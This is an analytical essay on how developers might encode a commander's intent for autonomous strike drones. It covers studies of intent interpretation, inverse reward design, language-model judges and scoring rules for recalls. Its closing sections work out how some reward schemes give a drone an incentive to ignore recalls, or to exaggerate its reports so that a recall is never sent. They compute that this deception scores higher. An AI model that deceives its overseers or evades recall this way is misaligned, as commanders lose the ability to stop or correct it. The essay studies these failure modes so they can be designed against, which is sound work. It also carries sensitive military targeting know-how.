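Commanders would prefer to write their intent as a paragraph and have a machine encode it, but even human subordinates are not very reliable at interpreting such a paragraph. *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) describes an exercise in which battalion commanders wrote orders and company commanders then responded to an unexpected change. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of 32 responses matched their intent, six of them not very well. Officers who had worked together longer did not do significantly better. Some disagreed about the meaning of "delay".

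In *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2022) measured how well a machine can turn a player's description of a strategy in the board game Risk into rated goals and constraints. They collected 1,053 examples in which a player placed troops, rated six goals from −100 to 100, chose up to eight constraints and described the strategy in writing. A goal might be to fight as many battles as possible, and a constraint might be to keep troops on a certain continent. They trained a small language model to recover the ratings and constraints from the text and the troop positions, and tested it on 30 new examples.

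| Average number correct | Goals (of 6) | Constraints (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The model had to place each goal in one of five ranges, so random guessing would get about 1.2 right. Today's language models are much stronger than GPT-3.5 and might beat all of these scores. But Tambwekar and colleagues suspect the task was hard partly because the writers may not have meant the same thing by a rating of 60. A stronger model can't recover a priority that the writer never expressed. The players also filled in their goals before writing, which may have led them to use the same terms, so an ordinary order could be harder to interpret. The researchers did not train an agent on the recovered goals.

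The closest work to an end-state reward is a Dutch paper, *How a machine can understand the command intent* (Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues, 2025). Software can test many plans in a simulated war game, but it needs a way to identify the plan that best serves the commander. People currently program the intent by hand, which takes valuable time. The paper's tool analyses the language and grammar of a freely written intent and extracts the relevant information. It presents its interpretation to the commander as a visual "back brief", then produces a computable measure of effectiveness, a score for how well a simulated plan achieves the intent.

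Schadd and colleagues also proposed a numerical measure of how well a machine has understood an intent, and showed the tool's results to platoon commanders of the 11th Airmobile Brigade. The commanders were pleasantly surprised by how much it understood and liked being able to check its interpretation. Their reaction is encouraging, but an officer can approve a summary without seeing what a policy trained on the underlying score would learn. Schadd and colleagues call the measure a first step towards connecting command intent with machine learning.

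The back brief may be the most useful part for a weapon. If the tool showed only "stop the column by destroying the bridge", a commander might approve it without noticing that it left out the brigade's advance. A better back brief would show how particular cases would be scored, such as a strike after the column has turned back. A commander who saw that such a strike lost no points would probably object.

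Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, trained an agent on objectives written in words. The researchers, from Airbus and the German armed forces, used ReLeGSim, a turn-based simulation in which the agent commands up to ten companies. The agent receives the operator's objective as text, along with the map and the state of the forces. It issues orders in a vocabulary of 22 tokens, including "attack", "move", "observe", the digits and two punctuation marks. Training was very slow in early trials with a larger vocabulary.

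The researchers built a separate reward for each priority. They began training with one fixed objective and some auxiliary rewards, then in later episodes drew several objectives at random and weighted their rewards. After a billion simulation steps, which took about a week on one server, the same policy attacked quickly when the text specified speed and protected its own units when the text specified few losses. Training with three priorities was slower at first but eventually produced a higher win rate than training with one.

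The words in this system select among rewards that people have already written, so typing a new purpose would not create a reward for it. Möbius and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and plan to add more flexible objectives and a larger vocabulary.

But the operator can change the objective during a mission, which suggests a way to handle recalls. "Break off" could be another objective, with its own reward for leaving the bridge alone, so the agent would have practised stopping as a separate task. Developers would still have to balance the rewards, as they would with a bonus for obeying recalls.

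### Giving a drone its key tasks

A U.S. Army statement of intent can also include key tasks, which the force as a whole must perform to reach the end state. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute, which also produced AGAMOTTO, proposes giving drones intent mainly through these tasks. They are discrete and well defined, so they translate most easily into instructions for a machine. A drone would have them stored from launch and revert to them if jamming cut its link to the operator.

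Corbett's example is reconnaissance. The drones have a list of enemy systems to look for, in order of importance, and a set of areas to search. When jamming cuts them off from their operator, they visit each area in turn and use object detection to find anything on the list. A drone that finds a target estimates its coordinates, then flies back towards its operator until it regains the link and can report. The operator can then give it the same intent again or a new one.

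One objection is that this turns intent back into task completion. The bridge drone's key task would be to destroy the bridge. If jamming cut the link, the drone would revert to that task and strike, even if the column had turned back. Such a drone averages 4 points, the same as one that ignores recalls. Corbett would also load the end state, but as "discrete instructions", which may not help with a change nobody anticipated.

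The Army has had trouble with key tasks even when people interpret them. Leakey (2015), in *Disciplined Initiative and The Commander's Intent*, writes that commanders' lists of key tasks grew so long that staffs couldn't tell what mattered, and that many staffs took them as instructions to follow a particular plan. The Army removed key tasks from the statement of intent in 2010 and restored them in 2012. Army doctrine said that key tasks were not specified tasks for any subordinate unit, which is close to the use Corbett has in mind for a drone. Leakey would replace them with a short list that gives the reason for each item, such as cutting the enemy's supply lines "to isolate his offensive capability".

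Kleiner and colleagues considered having commanders write their orders as strings of standard training tasks, which would have been easy to translate for the virtual commanders. They dropped the idea because it violated the Army's principle of issuing mission-type orders. Holder describes an experiment by Winner and colleagues that compared intent statements prescribing particular courses of action with statements listing priorities, such as how to weigh risk and cost. Teams given priorities had better shared understanding and were more adaptable. The subjects were people, but Holder suggests that clear priorities could also guide robots.

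There is still a good case for closed-ended tasks. Corbett argues that they ease ethical concerns about autonomy and keep humans involved in decisions to use force. In the reconnaissance example, a drone that continues after its purpose has lapsed wastes fuel and battery, but a person still receives its report and can decide that nobody should fire. A closed task is also easier to test. A drone whose only permitted target is the bridge can't attack the column in the middle of a town or break a dam upstream to flood the river, as a drone told only to keep the column from crossing might.

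A closed task can also include a condition. A commander could tell the drone with a camera to strike only if it sees armour on the road, which works well without radio contact unless the enemy uses decoys. The objection is therefore much weaker when the task includes a condition.

A closed list of tasks limits what a drone may attack, but the objection is about when it should stop. A designer could keep the list of permitted attacks closed and use the commander's purpose only to cancel them. The bridge would be the drone's only possible target, and the end-state reward would determine whether attacking it was still worthwhile. If the reward misrepresented the purpose, the drone might wrongly spare or destroy the bridge, but it could not choose a new target. The commander would give up some initiative. If the column headed for the ford, the drone would leave the bridge standing and could not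 attack the tanks as they crossed, whereas a lieutenant with the same orders might have found a way to stop them.

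## Inferring the commander's intent from orders, corrections and conduct

The reward machine didn't cover the case where the column headed for the ford, but an officer who knew the commander well might have guessed that the strike no longer served its purpose. Instead of writing out every such case, developers could have software infer what a commander wants from past orders, decisions, corrections and recalls. Subordinate officers routinely do this, and researchers have measured how well they do it.

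### How well officers infer intent

Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Shattuck, who taught behavioural science at West Point, ran the exercise Holder described, in which battalion commanders accepted only 17 of 32 responses. The commanders of four active-duty US Army battalions each received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back.

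Shattuck next wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, events had blocked the company's task, but the company could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. In both cases, the statement of intent contained enough information for the company commander to choose a response. The battalion commanders described what they expected each company commander to do, then judged what the company commanders proposed.

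Shattuck thought even 17 matches out of 32, or 53%, was too generous. In three of them, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the right answer by luck. In three others, the two plans differed substantially, but the battalion commander accepted the subordinate's because it was "along the right lines". Without these six, 11 of 32 matched, or 34%.

Company commanders who missed the intent generally hadn't referred to the written statement of it. Some put off acting until they knew more, or overlooked reports they already had about the enemy. One wanted to move a unit when there was no time to finish the move. Others stuck to their assigned task after a major event nearby put the larger goal at risk, as an agent rewarded for task completion would.

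With only 32 episodes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 69%, even if the episodes were independent. They weren't, because four battalion commanders did all the judging.

Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist who reviewed eight studies of this kind in *Command Intent* (Stouffer and Farley, 2008), makes the more basic objection that an intent can leave room for several good solutions. Shattuck asked whether subordinates had chosen the commander's own, so some of the 15 failures may have been acceptable. Stewart (2009) later suggests that American commanders tend to use intent to lead subordinates to a particular solution, whereas British ones use it to set a boundary. A drone trained to copy a commander's choices would be judged on whether it chose the commander's solution, while one trained on a reward could reach the same end in another way.

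Some experiments avoid this problem by asking staff whether statements about the commander's intent are true or false. In a multinational exercise that Stewart reviews, participants were right 70% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Staff who worked closer to the commander were better at spotting false statements. In an Australian experiment, three subordinate commanders largely agreed with one another about a scenario but not with their superior. Agreement among a thousand drones would be even weaker evidence that they had understood an order, because they would all run the same policy.

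Better communications don't reliably help people infer intent. *Interpreting Commander's Intent* (Thomas, Pierce and colleagues, 2007) tested two groups in an American and Singaporean exercise. One had text chat, email and a shared drive, and the other also had voice calls, video conferencing and shared maps. The better-equipped group scored 0.49 on a measure of how well people tell true statements from false ones, and the other group scored 1.35. Those scores mean about 60% and 75% correct for someone who doesn't lean towards either answer, yet both groups were about equally confident. The equipment may not explain the difference in scores, because the groups had different commanders and far more people in the less-equipped group had served in peacekeeping or similar operations.

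Intent is hard to infer from orders partly because they often omit the higher-level goals. The psychologist Gary Klein examined 35 intent statements from American field exercises, and Stewart notes that only eight gave those goals, while more than a third of the content described the plan. Klein thought the exercises might be partly responsible, because they didn't simulate the higher headquarters. Software that learned intent from orders like these would still mostly learn plans.

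### Learning a reward from conduct

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of someone's behaviour and produces a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a given reward. For the bridge, the input would be a log of past missions that records what the commander knew, the available options and what the commander ordered. The output is a reward, or several possible rewards with a probability for each, which developers can then use to train the drone.

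The method also needs an assumption about how people choose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply a common one to many kinds of human behaviour:

P(choice | r) = exp(β × r(choice)) / Σ exp(β × r(option))

Here r is a candidate reward, and the sum covers everything the commander could have chosen. The commander is more likely to choose options that r scores higher, and β sets how much more likely. At β = 0 the commander chooses at random, and at a very high β the commander almost always picks the best option. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of rewards under which the commander's actual choices were likely, and lowers that of the others.

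Learning a reward, rather than copying the commander's actions, can help a drone handle situations missing from the log. If no column in the log headed for a ford, a drone trained to imitate the commander has no example to follow, but one trained on the commander's inferred reward for keeping tanks off the far bank could still learn what to do if the simulator contained fords.

### Why conduct alone does not identify a goal

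A commander who calls off strikes when columns turn back may want to preserve the bridge or save the drone. To distinguish these goals, developers could look at what the commander does in other cases, such as when the drone has too little fuel to return.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that another ambiguity remains however many cases are observed. Behaviour depends on what people want and on how they turn wants into actions, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given some way of choosing actions. A commander who always spares the bridge at the right moment could be a competent officer who wants it standing, or one who wants it destroyed but always chooses the action least likely to destroy it.

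Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. The perfectly incompetent commander is about as simple to describe as the competent one, because the description only has to reverse both the goal and the way of pursuing it. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as a commander who wants nothing and just happens to act this way.

The proof implies that some assumption about the commander's competence always has to come from outside the data. Developers would assume that the commander isn't perfectly incompetent, as people do whenever they work out what someone else wants, but even a plausible assumption can be wrong.

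Military records also make poor data. There are often few recorded missions of any one kind, as RAND found for attacks on air defences. If one column in ten turns back, a log of ten missions has a 35% chance of containing no such case, and so no evidence of what the commander wants when a column turns back. The most informative cases, such as a strike called off because of secret negotiations, are likely to be classified, and a log may include the order but not the reason for it.

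Exercises supply more data, but few include a peace agreement that ends the fighting. Records from one war can also be misleading in the next. If headquarters watched live video from unjammed aircraft throughout the last war, the records would overstate how much it will know when the enemy is jamming the link.

### Recalls as training data

A recall is also a choice that developers can log and learn from. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between letting it carry on as planned and having it stay where it is. For the bridge drone, the formula becomes

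P(recall | r) = exp(β × r(stop)) / (exp(β × r(stop)) + exp(β × r(strike)))

A recall is therefore evidence for any reward that ranks stopping above striking. The earlier calculations took the commander's wishes from the table and treated a recall as evidence about the column. Here, developers find out afterwards where the column was, so they can use the recall to infer what the commander wanted.

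Suppose they have a large log from the headquarters in the bridge scenario. They know that a strike on an approaching column is worth +10 and want to learn what a strike is worth after the column has turned back. Headquarters recalled 2% of drones while the column was approaching and 95% after it had turned back. The first rate makes β about 0.39. With that β, the formula gives a late strike a value of about −7.6, but the true value is −50.

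Headquarters cared a great deal, but it missed 5% of the recalls because it didn't know that the column had gone. The formula, like Benavoli and colleagues' model, assumes that people err mostly between options of similar value, so it wrongly implies that headquarters was nearly indifferent. A drone trained on the inferred value would strike whenever the chance that the column was coming was above 43%, whereas the commander would want that chance to be at least 83%.

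Developers could avoid most of this error by logging what headquarters knew at the time and excluding cases in which the news hadn't reached it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

Even with a good model, a single recall has several possible explanations. The table below takes the recalls from the bridge scenario and adds ten recalls per 1,000 missions because of refugees on the bridge and five because of a ceasefire. The camera is right 99% of the time, as in the earlier example.

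| Reason for the recall | Recalls per 1,000 missions | Share of all recalls | Share after the camera detects armour | What it implies about the commander's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column has turned back | 95 | 74% | 3% | A late strike does harm |
| Headquarters made a mistake | 18 | 14% | 53% | Nothing |
| Refugees on the bridge | 10 | 8% | 29% | Their safety matters more than the strike |
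| Ceasefire | 5 | 4% | 15% | No strike is wanted, wherever the column is |

Software that always assumed the most likely reason for a recall would be right about most recalls. But after a sighting of armour, it would attribute every recall to a mistake, including those that protected refugees. Training a drone on that record would not teach it to spare a bridge with refugees on it.

A simple remedy is for headquarters to give a reason with each recall, or at the debriefing if there is no time during the mission. The drone could obey without the reason, but developers would need it to interpret the recall correctly.

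The type of order is also evidence of intent. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has decided against a milder correction. If headquarters recalls the drone when it could have told it to circle for ten minutes, the reason is less likely to be temporary, such as refugees who will soon finish crossing.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A written reward is evidence of what its designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. Alice never thinks of lava, so the reward doesn't mention it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it. But the reward worked well in the places Alice had in mind, and would have worked equally well there if she hated lava, so the robot should treat her view of lava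 as unknown.

Inverse reward design takes three inputs: the stated reward, the environment it was written for, and a set of rewards the designer might have meant. It returns a probability for each reward in the set:

P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

In this formula, w is one possible intended reward and P(w) is its prior probability. φ summarises the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training, such as how often the bridge comes down and how often the brigade can advance. w·φ measures how good that behaviour would be if w were the intended reward. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

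Suppose an officer writes a completion reward for the bridge and tests it in a simulator where the column always comes. The officer may want the bridge down regardless, with every strike worth +10, or may want what the original table describes. Both rewards favour the same behaviour in this simulator, so the drone can't tell from the stated reward which one the officer meant. If it starts by giving each a probability of one half, those probabilities don't change. Averaged over the two, a strike after a recall is worth about −15, so the drone should stop. It should stop as long as there is at least a one-in-five chance that the officer meant the table, even though the reward the officer wrote doesn't cover recalls or the brigade.

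Now suppose the officer tests the same reward in a simulator where one column in ten turns back, sees the drone destroy the bridge anyway, and keeps the reward. If β is 1 and the only other reward the officer could have written is the table, the chance that the officer meant the table falls to about 1%. The drone should then ignore recalls, the opposite of what it should do in the earlier case, because the officer has now seen what the reward does when a column turns back.

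This inference is only sound if the officer looked carefully at the results. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the stated reward produces approximately the best behaviour in the training environment. Designers don't always write such a reward. Under AGAMOTTO's standard reward, for example, the simulated squad collected points without killing any enemies.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world with lava that the designer had never seen. Combined with cautious planning, it led the robot around the lava, while a robot that took the reward literally drove through it. In another version, two sensors had always agreed in training, but some squares now matched the target on only one of them. The cautious robot went to a target that matched on both. A drone with a camera and a radar could likewise avoid attacking inflatable tanks that looked like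 armour only on camera.

However, an enemy can exploit this caution. If the drone holds back whenever a scene differs from its training, the enemy can protect a bridge by making it look unusual.

### Comparisons and questions

A commander who can't give a number for the harm of a late strike can probably still say which of two outcomes is better. In preference learning, a person sees pairs of outcomes, such as two simulated flights, and picks the better one in each pair. The software then fits a reward to those choices, using the same formula with only two options. Suppose two flights both end after the column has turned back, and the commander picks the one that leaves the bridge standing. That choice shows that a late strike does harm, but not how much.

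Asking the commander about risk can show how large the loss from a late strike is. If a timely strike is worth +10 and the commander would strike given a 90% chance that the column was coming, the loss must be less than 90 points. If the commander would not strike at 80%, the loss must be more than 40. These two answers give a much closer estimate than the large log of recalls did.

People may act differently in battle than they say they would at a desk. Stewart likewise cautions that officers' survey ratings of the parts of an intent statement may not predict what they would write. Jeon and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of evidence. In the simple environments they tested, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustments.

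Software can also choose which question to ask by predicting the commander's answer under each reward that is still possible, then picking the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Asking whether to strike a column that has turned back would help rule out some rewards, because the predicted answer depends on the reward, whereas it is the same under all of them while the column is still coming. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes inverse reward design as working partly in this way, asking the user about the situations where the reward is most uncertain. A weapon would have to ask most of its questions before launch, since it may have no link afterwards.

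Armies use a similar practice, the back brief, in which subordinates explain their plan to the commander before carrying it out. Shattuck's company commanders had all done this, but about half of their later responses still missed the intent, so explaining a plan seems to be a poor test of what someone will do when the plan fails.

Shattuck therefore proposed training sessions in which commanders and subordinates each respond to the same unexpected events and compare their reasoning. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested a similar method on 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Leaders put "what if" questions to their teams for 45 to 75 minutes and discussed the reasons behind the answers. Afterwards, subordinates' answers matched their leader's significantly better, and 70% of participants said they had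 learned something about the leader's intent. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from spending time together or answering the same kind of questionnaire twice.

The result also supports building a machine's back brief around particular cases instead of a summary of the order.

### Language models that decide like a particular person

Language models have learned a lot about what people usually want, which could make up for some of the missing data. Much of the military research on matching them to individuals comes from In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It examines whether people will hand difficult decisions to software that decides as they would. DARPA (2022) planned to give trusted people and algorithms the same scenarios and measure how closely their responses agreed. The first test case was battlefield triage, where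 experts often disagree about whom to treat first.

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios for *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, covering six attributes of a decision-maker, including fairness and moral desert. They showed that prompt instructions could align a model's choices with an attribute. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief and the person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, the thief more seriously. The baseline model treats the thief first, but a model told to give weight to moral desert treats the other person first.

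In later systems, a language model scores each option on every attribute, and a separate, simple calculation picks the option closest to a target profile. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses six attributes with seven levels each, which allows 117,649 profiles, and the model doesn't have to score the options again when the profile changes. In a weapon, this would let a new commander use the same system without retraining it.

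In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results for 64 military medical staff. Each person answered questions that measured attributes such as how far they favoured patients from their own unit. They then saw decisions by one AI whose profile matched theirs, one whose profile didn't and one with no profile. When they had to choose between the matched AI and the one with no profile, they picked the matched one 85% of the time. But the correlation between matching and trust was only 0.22 to 0.23, so matching accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

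The programme has since moved on to cybersecurity. DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions that people delegate from 60% in the first phase to 85%, according to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) by Kitware, one of the contractors. Britain held its own triage trials in October 2025, and the organisers told the medics only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement by the British defence laboratory Dstl, contains no results.

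A profile like this differs from a commander's intent because a medic's attributes are fairly stable, while the purpose of a strike can lapse within an hour. Even an AI that matched the commander perfectly would need to find out that the column had turned back. A close match can also copy a person's faults. For example, the software can reproduce a tendency to favour one's own unit, although the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment.

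For the bridge, it may be more useful to separate facts from values. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a method that asks a model how likely a patient is to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what it recommends. Comparing the answers shows how the model weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral. Researchers can also state the weights to the model in ordinary language and check whether its recommendations follow them. A similar test could show whether a weapon agent was using the commander's values. If it put the chance that the column was coming at 60% and still chose to strike, it would be giving too little weight to the harm of a late strike.

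People may still want a way to stop an agent that has learned their preferences. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), users of a civilian assistant that coordinated by email carried over their policies and templates between sessions. Their rating of how well the assistant reflected their values rose from 5.50 to 6.12 out of 7, but they still described a feature that flagged when the assistant should stop as critical to delegating safely.

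All of these methods assume there is a particular person to learn from. DARPA (2025) told companies interested in the programme that experts in triage disagree, and that "we need to understand what to align to". The same problem would arise for the bridge drone if the battalion commander wanted the bridge down and the brigade commander wanted it left standing.

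## Who scores the end state, and whose purpose counts at what time

Even if the battalion and brigade commanders agree and the developers know exactly what both want, the developers still need a scorer, a person or program that gives each simulated flight a number. They also have to decide at what time the commander's wishes count for scoring, because at launch the commander may want the bridge destroyed, and an hour later may want it left standing.

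### Measuring the task and measuring the purpose

American doctrine has separate names for the two things a scorer could measure. ALSSA's *Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual shared by the US armed services, defines a measure of performance as an indicator of how well a force carries out an action. A measure of effectiveness tracks change in the situation by comparing observations over time. The question for the first is "Are we doing things right?" and for the second, "Are we doing the right things?" In the bridge example, whether the bridge is down would be a measure of performance, and how much enemy armour is across the river at dawn would be a measure of effectiveness. A completion reward uses the first kind of measure, and an end-state reward uses the second.

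ALSSA warns that completing a task isn't enough to show that an operation worked, because the task may have been the wrong one or the enemy may have countered it. It says measures of effectiveness are typically challenging to choose, while measures of performance are typically simple. In its own example, the desired effect is to reduce enemy air forces near a capital city to less than 30%, but one suggested measure counts contacts with forces of platoon size or larger, which are ground units. The 2026 edition restored the detailed discussion of both measures that the previous edition, the US Air Force's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Operation Assessment* (2020), had dropped.

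A measure of effectiveness doesn't show what caused a change. If the column turns back on its own, no armour is across the river at dawn, and the measure is fully met even if the drone needlessly destroyed the bridge. The US Army's *The Operations Process* (2012, since replaced) explains that cause and effect are hard to connect in operations because every side keeps adapting to the others. ALSSA advises staffs to look for evidence against their favoured explanation.

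### The credit-assignment problem

Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty, the credit-assignment problem of working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result. A drone that makes one decision a second for an hour receives a single score, at dawn, for 3,600 decisions. Artillery, minefields and a neighbouring brigade also affect whether the column crosses.

Suppose the rest of the battle randomly moves the score up or down by about 50 points (one standard deviation), while a timely strike adds 10. The algorithm would need roughly 200 flights with a strike and 200 without before the difference between the averages reached twice its standard error. If the strike added only 1 point, it would need about 20,000 of each. A fast simulator can run that many flights, but it would be impractical for a person to rate them all.

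A simulator can remove much of this noise by running each battle twice with the same random events, once with the strike and once without. The difference between the two scores is the strike's value, as in the bridge table. But the enemy may react differently once the bridge is down, so the difference also depends on how well the simulator predicts that reaction. This method doesn't work for real strikes, because nobody can rerun a real battle without the strike.

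Developers could also score steps along the way instead of waiting for dawn. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate computers, uses a language model to judge which subgoal on a list each step is aimed at, whether that subgoal is feasible at the time, and whether the step makes progress towards it. For the drone, the subgoals might be to reach the bridge, line up and strike. Points for these steps would reward the drone for continuing after a recall, much as AGAMOTTO's squad collected points for moving closer to the enemy. The scorer would also need to check at every step whether the commander still wanted the subgoal.

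Any scorer also needs access to the facts that matter. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the records of a simulated customer-support agent, then showed a language model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the model flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the fault-free versions just as often because the text it read was identical. Similarly, a drone's report that the bridge is down may read the same whether or not a recall arrived first, so a scorer that saw only such reports couldn't penalise the drone for ignoring the recall.

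### Four kinds of scorer

The weighted formula for the bridge is an example of conditions coded in a simulator, and the computable measure that Schadd and colleagues derive from a written intent would be another. Commanders could instead watch replays and rate them. Developers could use some of those ratings to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how a commander would rate a flight. Developers could instead use a language model to judge each flight against the written intent.

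The most useful recent measurements come from agents that operate smartphone apps, so applying them to weapons is an inference. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had people label 931 recorded runs as successes or failures, then measured how often language models gave the same verdict. The delays in the table below are estimates. The 270-hour figure is based on a commander spending two minutes on each of 8,000 flights, the number of battles in the StarCraft II commander's training.

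| Scorer | Cost | Delay | Typical error | Measurement on phone runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded conditions | Programming for each kind of mission | Almost none | Ignores whatever the programmer left out | Matched the human labels on 94.6% of a subset |
| Commanders rating flights | About 270 hours | Weeks | Raters disagree | Two raters agreed 88.4% of the time |
| Reward model | Ratings for a sample of flights, then very little | Weeks to collect ratings, then almost none | Misjudges flights unlike those in the sample | A judge trained on web runs did worse than every judge in the main test |
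| Language model | 3,500 to 22,000 tokens (units of text or image) per run | Seconds per flight | Overlooks conditions in the instructions | Matched the human labels on 76% to 91% of runs |

The human raters only had to decide whether a phone task had succeeded. Judging whether a flight served a commander's intent is harder, and Shattuck's battalion commanders sometimes accepted a plan that differed substantially from their own. ALSSA says human opinion can offer "spectacular insight" but is vulnerable to hidden assumptions that may prove false.

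A reward model can score more cases than people have rated, but it has to generalise from their ratings. The judge trained on web runs did poorly on phones. The comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a reward model trained on ratings from one exercise might misjudge the first flight with refugees on the bridge.

Wang and colleagues also compared scorers by training copies of the same phone agent with rewards from either a coded checker or one of three language models. On a set of easy tasks, the agent trained with the checker reached a best success rate of 54.6%, while those trained with the language models reached 39.9% to 45.4%. They measured success with the checker, which may have favoured the agent trained on it.

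Two of the language models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen, were equally accurate overall, but Qwen marked more failed runs as successes. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 had a peak success rate 2.7 percentage points higher than the one trained with Qwen, which suggests that rewarding failures harms training more than rejecting successes does. The evidence is weak, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

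When nearly all the Qwen-based judges got a case wrong, they had usually passed a failed run. Often they had overlooked a condition, such as a requirement to pick the nearest car park. "Unless recalled" is a condition of the same kind. Judges based on GPT-5-mini more often made the opposite mistake and rejected successful runs.

Agreement with people was closer in *iPrefBench* (2026), another test of phone agents, where a language model and a human rater agreed on 97% of tasks in 100 runs. But only one person rated each run, so the result doesn't show how often a second person would have agreed.

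A written checklist seems to help language models judge battle plans. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could tell if AI-written plans broke the law of armed conflict. With checklists from military lawyers, the models matched the experts' verdicts 88.9% of the time on average and wrongly condemned 6.2% of the lawful plans. Without the checklists, they matched 71.1% of the time and wrongly condemned 20% of the lawful plans. The test had only 27 scenarios and concerned legality, which is easier to put in a checklist than a commander's intent.

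Rules also make a judge more consistent. Wargames need referees to decide whether a player's move succeeds, and in *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had language models referee 378 scripted moves from nine games. The model set each move's difficulty, and a die roll then settled the result. Epstein kept the moves and die rolls fixed, so any change in the results came from the model. A second run changed 3% to 6% of the results when the model started from a rulebook's difficulty and adjusted it, and 14% to 16% when it set the difficulty on its own. These figures don't show whether the rulings were correct.

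For training, consistent errors are worse than random ones. If a scorer reversed 15% of its pass-or-fail verdicts at random, the average score gap between good and bad flights would shrink by 30%, but good flights would still score higher. The drone would learn more slowly. If the scorer always passed strikes made after a recall, more training would only reinforce the mistake.

Overall accuracy can hide such a mistake. In the bridge scenario, the column is still coming in nine missions out of ten. If the drone always strikes, a judge that passes every strike is right 90% of the time, about as often as the best judge of phone runs. But a drone trained on its verdicts would learn to ignore recalls. Average scores can mislead too. Epstein found that a panel of four models disagreed with the rulebook on 40 of the 378 moves, while the number of successes changed by only eight.

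Mohammadi recommends comparing a judge's verdicts on matched pairs of runs. Developers could show the judge two flights that differ only in whether the column had turned back before the strike, and check that it gives a much lower score to the flight where it had. They could do the same for flights with and without a recall.

### Which moment's purpose the scorer uses

Even a scorer that interprets every flight correctly needs a rule for whose wishes count and when. If the drone receives a recall and strikes anyway, the scorer could use what the commander wanted at launch, what the commander wanted when sending the recall, or what the commander would have wanted knowing the facts that emerged later. The table shows the strike's score under each rule, using the 113 recalls in 1,000 missions from the original scenario.

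| Purpose the scorer uses | Column has turned back (95 missions) | Recall is a mistake (18 missions) | Average for striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| At the recall, as the commander saw it | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| In hindsight | −50 | +10 | −40 |

If flights are scored against the commander's purpose at launch, every strike scores +10, so the agent again has an incentive to ignore recalls, as it did under the completion reward. Developers could make this mistake without noticing, for example by having a language model judge flights against the written order without giving it the later messages.

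If the scorer judges a strike by what the commander wants at the time of the recall, the drone learns to obey the recall. A commander who recalls the drone believes the purpose has lapsed, so a strike scores −50 even if that belief is wrong, and the drone gives up the 18 useful strikes. This rule also fails when the column turns back and headquarters doesn't notice. The commander still wants the strike, so it scores +10, and the drone has no reason to look for signs that the column has gone.

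Scoring in hindsight fixes that problem, and the original bridge table used this rule. The drone without a camera still learns to obey recalls, while one that has sighted armour still learns to override commanders who are probably wrong. A recall to protect refugees also looks like a mistake if the scorer doesn't know about the refugees.

A mixed rule avoids most of these problems. If headquarters sent a recall, any later strike scores −50; otherwise, the scorer uses the facts. The reward machine for the bridge worked this way once its event was "recall sent". However, the score then depends on whether headquarters sends a recall, which the drone's own reports can affect.

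### When the drone's reports affect the recall

Suppose the drone with a camera can prevent a recall by exaggerating how close the column is. Under the mixed rule, a drone that reports honestly, strikes on sighting armour and obeys recalls averages 8.73 points. If it exaggerates every time it sights armour, and so prevents any recall, it averages 8.86. The gain comes from preventing mistaken recalls, but the same exaggeration would also prevent a recall meant to protect refugees.

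The incentive to prevent recalls is stronger if the scorer uses only what the commander wanted. Each prevented recall turns a 0 into a +10, so a drone without a camera could gain up to 1.13 points by preventing every recall, even though most would be justified.

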